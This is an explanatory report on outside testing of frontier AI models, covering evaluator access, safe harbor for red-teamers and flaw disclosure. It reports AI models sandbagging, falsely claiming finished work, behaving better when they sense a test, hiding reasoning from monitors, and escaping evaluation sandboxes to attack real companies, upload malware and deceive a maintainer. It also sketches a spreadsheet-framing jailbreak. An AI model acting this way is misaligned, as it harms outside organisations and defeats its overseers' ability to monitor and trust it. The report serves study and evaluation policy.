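| AL3, white-box | Also activations, full access to the filters and further ways to train the model; complete internal test reports; more than 20 working days | Hidden behaviour that does not appear in answers; internal signs that the model recognises a test | Anything that current methods cannot interpret |

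AL2 can save time because it lets evaluators see token probabilities. Before a model writes each token, it calculates how likely every possible next token is. If a dangerous answer consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, the model will produce it with probability 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02, or one in 10,000. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can calculate this without sampling any answers, while one who sees only the output would need about 10,000 attempts to expect the answer once. However, this works only for wording the evaluator has thought of, and a model that reasons before answering can reach the same answer by many routes.

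Further training can reveal abilities that nobody knows how to prompt for. If a model that fails a task succeeds after training on a few hundred worked examples, it probably had most of the ability already. This matters most when customers can also retrain the model, since they could bring out the same ability.

SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 did not meet AL1 because it lasted six weekdays instead of 20 and SecureBio had no version of the model that answered freely. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it had most of the access to the model itself that AL1 requires. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to what the EU code calls "best practice", meaning accepted practice among developers, but companies usually give testers much less time than AL1 requires. Government institutes have sometimes received more access. OpenAI and Anthropic have given CAISI and UK AISI some of what AL2 includes, namely details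 of how their filters work and the scores those filters assign.

Deeper access cannot fully make up for a short testing period. Access to token probabilities reduces the number of samples an evaluator needs, but evaluators given activations must interpret them before using them. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before release. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop.

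### When the model recognises the test

In 2024, before the models in the table were released, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outsiders needed white-box access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, cite that paper for the finding that black-box methods are unreliable at detecting jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that change how a model behaves). A model with a backdoor might answer every question safely unless the prompt contains a certain phrase, which an evaluator is unlikely to guess.

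Since then, models' growing ability to recognise tests has strengthened the case for white-box access. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it recognises as tests and in 10% of all others. If it recognises half of an evaluator's tests, the evaluator will measure a misbehaviour rate of 6%, while users whose requests it never mistakes for tests will see 10%.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that measured this effect in OpenAI's o3. The researchers edited the model's written reasoning and counted covert actions, such as hiding important information from the user. When they removed remarks about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the remarks themselves.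 But editing may also disturb the reasoning in other ways, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The experiment required changing the model's reasoning partway through, which an evaluator with ordinary black-box access could not have done.

The problem also makes good results harder to interpret. In 2025, *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reported that GPT-5 sometimes deliberately underperformed to avoid losing abilities. In 2026, GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that did not underperform on any of Apollo Research's tasks of this type. In a related test, which gave the model a reason to score below 50%, it scored 99.6%, but in 52% of those runs it showed at least moderate suspicion that it was being tested. It may have been honest regardless, or it may have answered honestly because it suspected a test. Recognising tests did not improve all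 of its behaviour, though. On Apollo's impossible programming task, it falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of runs, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

Reading the model's reasoning catches only the suspicions it writes down. Anthropic searched the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found signs that it recognized a test without saying so in 6.5% of cases, while it mentioned a test in only 0.8%. Another Anthropic method found such signs in 16% of cases where the model had said nothing. The tests may have differed, so these figures do not show which method is more accurate, but both suggest that counting written remarks misses most test recognition.

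OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026, is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. This makes written reasoning, one of the best tools black-box evaluators have, less reliable. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in tests without being caught. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, Apollo Research recorded much less falsified data from Astra than from GPT-5.6 Sol. That may be an improvement, but METR had warned in June that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour could also mean that a model had learned to hide it. METR thinks a traditional pre-release test cannot settle the question, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems, of the kind that embedded evaluators later received.

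Apollo Research therefore asks companies to give outside evaluators activations, raw reasoning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and the ability to retrain it. If a company can suppress a model's internal signs of recognising a test during its own tests, Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent tool. Anthropic used such a tool on two models and saw some forms of misbehaviour increase.

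These proposals would also give Apollo Research more to work with. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. The evidence for white-box access comes from open models and from developers' work on their own models. That evidence is a good reason to try it, but cannot show how much an outside team would find in two or three weeks.

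### Why developers set limits

The risk of theft is the most serious objection. Researchers have used token probabilities to work out details of a commercial model's size and design, and activations could reveal more. An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. A model version without safeguards could help a dishonest evaluator attack someone, and an agent can do damage during a test even when the testers are honest. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test in July 2026, as Axios reported.

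A developer can reduce the risk of theft by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting evaluators send requests to them. This makes copying the whole model much harder, though someone could still infer details from the results. Charnock and colleagues think companies can already offer AL2. Their case is convincing for token probabilities and further training, since companies have offered both before. It is weaker for activations, which reveal more and have not yet been used by outsiders on a closed model.

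Longer tests also cost more money and take more staff time. Employees have to set up accounts, answer questions, fix faults and supervise the more sensitive work, often in the busy weeks before a launch. OpenAI might have had to delay the release of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max if it had given METR another two weeks after the bug.

Starting earlier would avoid some of the delay, but the evaluator may then test a version that changes before release. This happened to SecureBio even with GPT-5.5. The released model differed slightly from the checkpoints SecureBio had tested, so it planned to run its tests again. One solution would be to give evaluators an early checkpoint to develop their tests and reserve several days for repeating the most important ones on the final version. METR received checkpoints in roughly this order in November 2025, but the bug used up much of the time.

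Outside evaluators often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits, according to Axios. In that case, a higher limit may help them more than an extra week of testing.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside work: some organisations run their own tests, others review OpenAI's methods, and individual specialists try the model on tasks from their field and judge how much it helps. OpenAI says it gives deeper access when a test needs it. For GPT-5, biology and cybersecurity testers had versions with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read the model's reasoning. SecureBio's later experience with GPT-5.5 shows that an evaluator cannot count on getting the same access to the next model.

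When an experiment is too expensive for outsiders to repeat, having them review its methods can be a sensible alternative. Before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, OpenAI ran an experiment to find out how dangerous it could become if someone retrained it for harmful purposes. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing results with reviewers and changed its procedure in response to some of their advice. Reviewers can find flaws in a method this way, but they have to trust that the developer has shown them all the relevant results.

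OpenAI offers to pay every evaluator, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the findings. Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. It says it does this to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. The contract excerpts it has published treat the outputs of unreleased models, and anything the evaluator discovers by using them, as confidential. "Unreleased" applies to individual versions, so a finding about a checkpoint that never reaches the public can remain confidential after the final model is released. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

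According to METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check for confidential material and leave METR's conclusions alone. METR says it changed no conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat either evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". It still supports the arrangement as a way to develop outside testing without first negotiating a formal oversight role.

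Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher who said that evaluators have to stay on companies' good side, told Axios that short windows and limited access both seemed "downstream of this problem". Even if OpenAI never blocks a report, an evaluator that depends on it for access to the next model has a reason to accept six working days when it needs 20, and to publish what it can instead of refusing to take part.

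## Researchers who test without a contract

Anyone with an ordinary account can test a public AI model and publish the results without asking the developer, whereas invited evaluators usually have to agree to terms for both. Outsiders have found that requests in less common languages can get past a model's safeguards, and that customers can remove safeguards through a company's own retraining service. But the developer can close the account, and may be able to sue. In March 2024 a group of researchers published an open letter, signed by more than 350 people, asking AI companies to promise not to sue people who test in good faith or close their accounts.

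### Bans and lawsuits

The paper behind the letter, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), compares the policies of seven developers. The developers' terms of service, the contract that every user accepts, generally forbid attempts to get harmful output. A researcher who asks for a poison recipe to test whether the model refuses may therefore break the same rule as someone who wants the poison.

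A ban is the most likely consequence of testing without a contract. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and, most often, the image-generator company Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its images plagiarised existing work. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions and had difficulty opening new accounts because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses. Boucher, who had publicised a flaw in another generative AI system, lost his account after a journalist reproduced the flaw and wrote about it. The company gave no explanation and allowed no appeal.

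The threat of a ban also affects the quality of research. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, quoted a team that "only conducted a small experiment due to the rate limit and account suspension risks". A researcher who stops after 20 harmless answers for fear of a ban can rule out only failure rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence.

It is hard to know how much research such fears prevent. Longpre and colleagues drew on informal conversations with people who had gone ahead with their tests, so their evidence leaves out those who gave up. They also found that OpenAI was often lax about enforcing its rules. At a workshop summarised by Stanford HAI, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that real examples of discouraged research would help the case for legal protection.

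Lawsuits are less likely but far more expensive. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil suits against people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. A developer could argue that jailbreaking its model falls under the act, although the legal position is complicated. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI similarly alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

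### The copyright exemption

Another American law, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. Security researchers already have one. In the round that ended in October 2024, AI researchers asked for another covering tests for biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output. They said the law discouraged them from getting past safeguards such as account checks. Opponents replied that the proposed wording was broad enough to cover Blu-ray players, and that the researchers had not specified which locks they meant to bypass.

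The Librarian refused the request, according to the Federal Register (2024). The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a government agency that advises on these exemptions, had supported the request. It thought section 1201 did not apply to most of the planned research but that certain prompts might violate it. The Register of Copyrights concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own platforms, so an exemption would not help. This is a fair point about bans, because permission to bypass a digital lock would not reopen an account that Midjourney had closed.

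Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the refusal was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* treats the reasoning as good news, because the Office clarified that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. That makes a copyright claim less likely to succeed, though a court could still disagree. The clarification does not cover the computer-fraud law or the terms of service. The Librarian urged Congress to consider the wider issue, and researchers can request an exemption again in the next round, due in 2027.

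### Two kinds of protection

Since the law offered so little, the open letter's signatories asked companies for two promises. One is a legal safe harbor, under which a company agrees not to sue anyone who does good-faith research under its published rules. In the wording Longpre and colleagues propose, the company treats the testing as authorised under the computer-fraud law, makes no claim under section 1201 and waives any terms of service that would forbid the research. If someone else sues the researcher, the company makes it known that the research was in good faith. A company's promise does not bind prosecutors, and generating some material, such as sexual images of children, can be illegal whatever the purpose.

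With a technical safe harbor, the company promises to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise the researcher's account, offers an appeal against suspensions, and restores accounts that it should not have closed. Researchers also need a legal safe harbor, because they could still face a lawsuit even if they kept their accounts. Legal protection alone is not enough either, since the company could close a researcher's account on the first day of testing.

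In return, researchers test only the systems the company has opened to them, leave other people's data alone and report flaws promptly. They keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Both promises depend on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. When the paper appeared, Meta and Anthropic had safe harbors for security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this. A company could withdraw its protection from anyone who embarrassed it. Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition of a legal safe harbor is that companies give up this discretion. Under their proposal, researchers could show afterwards, in court if necessary, that they had followed the rules.

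They suggest two ways to protect researchers' accounts. Universities and non-profit organisations could approve researchers in advance, give them access under the institution's own keys and answer for any misuse. Alternatively, the company could make the first decision, and an independent reviewer could hear appeals within a fixed time, such as 30 days. The second option is easier for a company to accept, but a researcher whose account is wrongly closed still loses up to a month of access, during which the model may change.

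### One flaw in four models

A protected researcher still has to tell the right people about a flaw. In 2025 Longpre and others proposed a standard report for flaws in general-purpose AI, rules of engagement defining what researchers may do, and coordinated disclosure to every affected developer. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends a similar system, in which a coordination centre labels each report and forwards it to subscribers. For example, Meta could subscribe to reports labelled "Llama 3.3", and a government agency could subscribe to those about cybersecurity.

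Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a working version of such a system in *FLARE-AI*. They reviewed 12 existing channels for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The channels' forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three channels accepted anonymous reports, and they found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors.

Imagine that Amara, a doctoral student, gets a chatbot to explain how to produce a toxic gas. She lays out the request as a half-empty spreadsheet, and the model fills in the missing steps. This works in 12 of 20 attempts. The same trick also works on two rival chatbots and an open-weight model. Her tests have probably broken three companies' terms of service, so without a technical safe harbor she could lose three accounts before she has reported anything.

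FLARE-AI's form begins with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Amara answers no, yes and no. If she had answered yes to the third, the form would have directed her to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report, because possessing or sending the evidence can itself be a crime.

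Only six fields are required, but Amara fills in more. She gives each model's version and says whether she used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need these details, yet most existing forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. Amara also records how often the trick worked. If it succeeds 60% of the time, an employee who tries it once has a 40% chance of seeing nothing wrong and might close the report.

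She then labels the four models. The software suggests sending the report to their developers, incident databases, and coordinating bodies such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long handled software flaws that affect several companies. Amara chooses who receives it. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default, which makes it a less attractive target for attackers looking for unfixed flaws.

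The first company adds a filter within a week. The second retrains its model, which takes two months. The third has changed its model since Amara's test and cannot reproduce the flaw, so it asks for her logs. The developer of the open-weight model releases a corrected version but cannot change the copies that people have already downloaded.

Amara tests the first company's filter with another 20 attempts, and all of them fail. But 20 failures could easily be luck if the filter has only reduced the success rate from 60% to 5%. At that rate, she would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. She has to keep testing after her report, so she needs protection from a ban then as well as before it. After 90 days she publishes an account of the spreadsheet trick without the exact prompt.

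The evidence for FLARE-AI so far comes mainly from trials in which security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. These trials led to improvements in the form but did not measure whether developers repair flaws sooner, which Longpre and colleagues list as future work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop the system, which should make them more willing to read its reports, but it does not require them to act.

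### The example of software security

Campaigners for a safe harbor often point to software security, where researchers already have much of what they want. Many companies publish rules for testing and promise not to sue people who follow them, and some pay rewards known as bug bounties. In 2022, according to CyberScoop, the US Department of Justice announced that it would stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research under the computer-fraud law. Researchers also have an accepted procedure for reporting what they find. Nicholas Carlini, who tested software for flaws before moving to AI at Google DeepMind, told the Stanford HAI workshop that his earlier work had clear rules about whom to tell and when, but that for AI he writes a paper and posts it online.

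Some of this experience applies directly to AI. Casey Ellis, the founder of the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, argued at the workshop that finding flaws in AI is very similar to finding them in software. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon estimated that ordinary good practice in software development would have prevented about half the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. An AI company, like any other, can leave a database open to the internet, and a tester who finds it needs no new procedure.

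The comparison with security research is less useful when researchers test for harmful answers. Security researchers can often buy a device and attack their own copy, and the copyright exemption for security research requires a lawfully acquired device or the system owner's authorisation. Most leading AI models run only on the developer's computers, so banning a researcher's account usually ends the research. This helps explain why Meta's Llama models, which researchers can run themselves, had become popular for such work by 2024, alongside OpenAI's widely used models.

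People also disagree more about what counts as a flaw. Nearly everyone agrees that software needs repair if it lets a stranger read a customer's messages, but when a chatbot writes a one-sided political essay, one developer may call it a failure and another may say it did what the user asked. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as any condition that lets someone violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This covers nearly everything that researchers worry about, but developers will dispute many of the reports. At the workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, presented a scheme that includes a process for settling such disputes.

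Repairs also differ between software flaws and jailbreaks. When several programs share a faulty piece of code, its maintainers can fix it once and the other developers can install the fix. Amara's four models may share no code, and each developer has to find its own fix. A software fix often removes the flaw completely, whereas a new filter may only make a jailbreak succeed less often, or block it when it uses a spreadsheet but not when it uses a half-empty form.

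### What developers promise now

In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found that none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection. The table combines their findings with those of the 2024 paper and the FLARE-AI survey. Companies can change their terms at any time, so the older entries may be out of date.

| Developer | What it protected or allowed | Main limit | Year of evidence |
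|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, research on "model issues" and some academic safety research | Unclear how far the protection extends | 2025 |
| Anthropic | Security research; rewards for jailbreaks that work across high-risk subjects | Unclear how far the protection extends | 2025 |
| Cohere | Stress tests and adversarial attacks, if the researcher reports the results | No explicit legal promise | 2025 |
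| Google | Security research | Its reward programme covers three of four types of prompt attack; complaints about harmful content go elsewhere | 2025–2026 |
| Meta | Security research | Meta alone decides what is good faith | 2025 |
| Inflection and Midjourney | No safe harbor | Users could appeal against a penalty | 2024 |

The campaign changed some policies. OpenAI widened its safe harbor after reading a draft of the 2024 paper, and Anthropic began its jailbreak rewards after the paper appeared. OpenAI also invites hackers "acting in good faith" to report vulnerabilities, bugs and security flaws, and its bug-bounty programme has detailed rules.

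Many promises to protect researchers still cover only security testing. IBM's (2025) policy, for example, defines good-faith research as testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability". Someone who tests whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women could not be sure of protection under that definition.

New standard terms may close this gap. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug-bounty programmes for other companies, announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a text for authorising and protecting people who test AI systems. CyberScoop reports that it also covers AI safety and unintended behaviour. Standard terms save researchers from interpreting a different policy for every developer. However, HackerOne has a commercial interest in more companies inviting such tests, and its terms protect a researcher only if the developer adopts them.

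HackerOne's older standard terms for software leave much undecided. They exclude extortion and advise researchers to ask before doing anything borderline. If the two sides disagree about good faith, they should look to "common security research best practices". Software researchers have decades of practice to consult, but AI researchers have much less and may not agree on how many dangerous answers a tester needs to collect before stopping.

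### Could attackers claim the protection?

A company that promises not to punish researchers might also protect criminals who pretend to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what a person did, which a court or reviewer can examine afterwards. Someone who extracts a poison recipe and never reports the flaw has not followed the rules, so the promise does not protect them.

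This answer works well for the legal safe harbor. An attacker who hides from the company gains nothing from its promise not to sue, and one who reports the flaw gives the company a chance to fix it. The answer is weaker for the technical safe harbor, because account bans limit how many times an attacker can try. Even an attack that rarely works will probably succeed if the attacker can keep trying, so an attacker benefits from having an account that the company hesitates to close. The recipe may already be in use by the time anyone examines the attacker's conduct.

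For this reason, Longpre and colleagues sketch a system in which researchers register before they start, giving their name, account key, institution, timetable and the forbidden subjects they plan to test. If the company's monitoring flags an unregistered account, the company can suspend it at once. If the account is registered, the company checks whether the researcher belongs to a recognised institution, whether the requests match the plan, and whether the researcher shows any sign of having broken the disclosure rules.

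Suppose that, among the accounts a company flags, 20 belong to researchers and 100 belong to impostors who claim to be researchers. A reviewer who judges nine claims in ten correctly would clear 18 researchers and 10 impostors, so more than a third of the cleared accounts would belong to impostors. Now suppose the reviewer considers only accounts that were registered before they were flagged, and that all the researchers but only 10 of the impostors had registered. The same reviewer would clear 18 researchers and one impostor. This invented example shows why registration helps even if the reviewer gets no better at spotting lies.

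Prior review by a university would make false claims harder still, since an impostor would have to deceive people who could check their identity and research record. But it would also exclude some of the people the campaign set out to protect. The artist whom Midjourney suspended might not have belonged to any recognised research institution. Registration also requires a name, and some researchers want to report anonymously because they fear retaliation. A company could let unaffiliated researchers register with a reference from someone it trusts, or protect them only when they test less dangerous subjects, such as copied film images, which do not need the same checks as nerve-agent recipes.

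Limits on publication address a different danger, that attackers will learn a new trick from an honest report. Under the rules in the 2024 paper, researchers keep a flaw confidential until the agreed period ends, or for longer if publishing the details would be illegal. The deadline also stops a developer from ignoring a report indefinitely. But waiting 90 days helps little if nobody can repair the flaw, as with the downloaded copies of the open-weight model in Amara's case. Publishing her exact prompt on day 91 would help attackers as much as publishing it on day 1. If she describes only the general trick, companies that use those copies can add their own filters, but other researchers will find it harder to check her results.

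## Outside cybersecurity tests that reached real systems in 2026

Campaigners for a safe harbor accept that researchers must leave other people's data alone. In 2026 several AI models broke that rule by getting into real companies' systems while invited evaluators were testing their hacking ability. In most cases nobody noticed at the time.

The usual test of hacking ability is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of text. Evaluators often switch off the developer's filters against hacking for these tests. The main protection for outsiders is then the sandbox, the isolated set of computers on which the model works.

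### One contractor, several developers

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular, which builds and runs cybersecurity tests for leading AI developers. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Irregular is one of the few organisations in the world that can run advanced hacking tests.

The prompts in its exercises told the models that they had no internet access. They did have access, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found six, across three incidents, in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. While collecting transcripts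 for METR in August, it found a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed.

OpenAI described a similar case in its 4 August post, *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026). Meta's models also escaped the test environment during Irregular's tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

| Model under test | What it did | Who was harmed |
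|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the invented target, in four runs | The company; the model copied user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python code | Owners of 15 systems that ran it, including a security company whose database the model entered |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | That company |
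| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Organisations that Anthropic has not named |
| An OpenAI model | Broke into a real website with the same name as the invented target | The website's owner |
| Meta's models | Reached the internet and broke into outside systems | Outside organisations |

CTech reports that Irregular's own investigation found the disclosures all came from a single exercise, for which an engineer had chosen a company name that matched a real web address. This fits the OpenAI case and the attack by Opus 4.7. But Anthropic says its first three incidents came from three different exercises, so the name cannot explain all the incidents, though the open connection can.

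Outsiders have little evidence to settle the point. Irregular has said there are no active issues, although its audit is still under way, and it has promised a paper on good practice without giving a date. A critic named Woodward told The Record, "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader."

Anthropic has also changed its view of its models. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in Claude, reasoning that Claude had treated real systems as part of the exercise because the prompt described a simulation. It withdrew much of that explanation in September, after its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the targets were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.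 Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same computer outputs without the rest of the run were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. The internal research model had stopped by itself once it realised its target was real. In July Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign about newer models, but the internal model kept attacking in most of the later reruns.

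### The British institute's open connection

UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models in late July. The prompt named the simulated networks the agents were to attack, but did not specify what they could do on the internet. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

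Most of these cases came from one agent running on Mythos 5. It tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute has found no real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

Nobody was watching the test live. General security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. Later that day the institute disabled all users' access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

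Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). These rates are a poor basis for comparing the models because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed. Sealing each run in its own sandbox would have improved the measurements and protected the public.

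### The pause and the new conditions

Anthropic says it stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, but UK AISI began its runs with Mythos 5 two days later. Anthropic has since said the external part of the pause applied to pre-release models, which may explain why it did not cover the institute's test. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also suspended some of its higher-risk training for several weeks.

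By 31 August external tests had resumed, on conditions set out in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). They apply to outside organisations that test pre-release Claude models with reduced hacking safeguards on their own systems:

- Seal the sandbox. By default its only outside connection should go to the model itself, and the evaluator should check this before every evaluation.
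- Have the model look for a way out first, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it finds one.
- Confirm that the task can be solved.
- State the targets, permitted actions and network limits in the prompt, and phrase them as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access").
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

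The first condition would have prevented the incidents in Irregular's tests. Trial runs alone probably would not have revealed the danger. Incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, 1,000 trial runs would have about a 96% chance of producing no incidents. The rate must have been much higher in the few exercises with an open connection, but an evaluator who checks the connection does not need to know it.

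Unsolvable tasks have become more dangerous as models have improved. Broken tasks in the international network's July 2025 exercise led to misleadingly low scores. In some of UK AISI's runs a year later, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the permitted limits. A more capable and persistent agent may respond to such a fault by going outside those limits. Faulty prompts do not fully explain this behavior, though, because agents also went outside the limits in runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

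A prompt that falsely says there is no internet access can mislead the model by giving it a reason to treat every website it reaches as fake. An instruction not to use the internet still makes sense if the connection turns out to be open. Judging from the reruns, clearer limits would have helped more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5.

Anthropic tested its new live monitors on the past incidents and found that they reliably catch such behaviour. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like. Another kind of monitor, which reviews the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. Evaluators therefore need an alarm triggered by network traffic, regardless of how the model explains that traffic.

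OpenAI's post of 4 August sets no such conditions. In it, the company promises to review how it agrees the scope of a test, decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and sets expectations for isolation, passwords, monitoring and stopping a test. OpenAI also said it would bring together government institutes, evaluators and other developers to work on shared practices. UK AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test, and is adding live monitoring and checks that tasks can be solved.

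The new rules make evaluators less independent. An evaluator who wants to give a pre-release Claude model internet access must first work out with Anthropic whether anyone could reliably detect and halt a run that goes wrong. This is reasonable after what happened, but it gives Anthropic a say over the most realistic tests. Discussing the details may also reveal what the evaluator plans to ask, though encrypted testing could reduce this problem.

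### A matrix of access and risk

In May 2026, two months before the first of these disclosures, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published a method for matching safeguards to access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and the advice of 39 experts. Google supported the project, and its acknowledgements include Omer Nevo of Irregular.

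Their access–risk matrix lists kinds of access down the side and kinds of risk across the top. Each cell contains a rating. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without this access, "medium" that the access makes an attack noticeably easier, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. Some cells are marked "not applicable". The risks are:

- theft of the model;
- reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model;
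- manipulation, in which someone alters the model itself;
- jailbreaks;
- weaponisation, in which someone uses the model to do harm in the world;
- accidental exposure of sensitive information about the model;
- stolen credentials, such as passwords;
- lingering access, which remains open after the agreed period.

| Access | Risks rated high | Risks marked not applicable |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading answers | Jailbreaks | Manipulation |
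| Reading the model's internals | Theft, accidental exposure | Manipulation, lingering access |
| Changing the model's internals | Manipulation, jailbreaks, weaponisation, lingering access | Reconstruction |
| Settings, such as standing instructions | None | Theft, reconstruction, weaponisation |
| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure | Theft, lingering access |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Theft, lingering access |
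| Tools and network connections | Lingering access | All except jailbreaks and lingering access |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, lingering access | None |

The risk of giving someone access to a model depends on what the access lets them do, not only on how deep it is. Someone who can read a model's weights can copy them, but someone who can change them can also remove the safety training or plant a hidden trigger. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access. They rate asking the model questions among the least risky overall, but high for jailbreaks and medium for theft, because a competitor could train a new model on a large number of answers. The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative.

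For each risk, they propose technical, procedural and contractual measures. To guard against theft, for example, a developer can keep the weights in a secure environment that does not allow exports, log and review the evaluator's sessions, and require the evaluator to destroy data afterwards. To guard against stolen credentials, it can require hardware security keys and assess the evaluator's security before granting access. It can also set access to expire automatically. The developer is responsible for every technical measure and shares responsibility for nearly all the others with the evaluator.

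In the Mythos 5 incident, Irregular's exercise combined question-and-answer access to a model without its filters with a set of network-connected tools. The matrix gives tools only two ratings, medium for jailbreaks and high for lingering access, but nobody jailbroke Mythos 5 or kept using it after the agreed period. Weaponisation is rated medium for question-and-answer access and not applicable for tools, but Hurel and colleagues define it as something an adversary does, and this test had no adversary. No column therefore covers the owners of the 15 affected systems.

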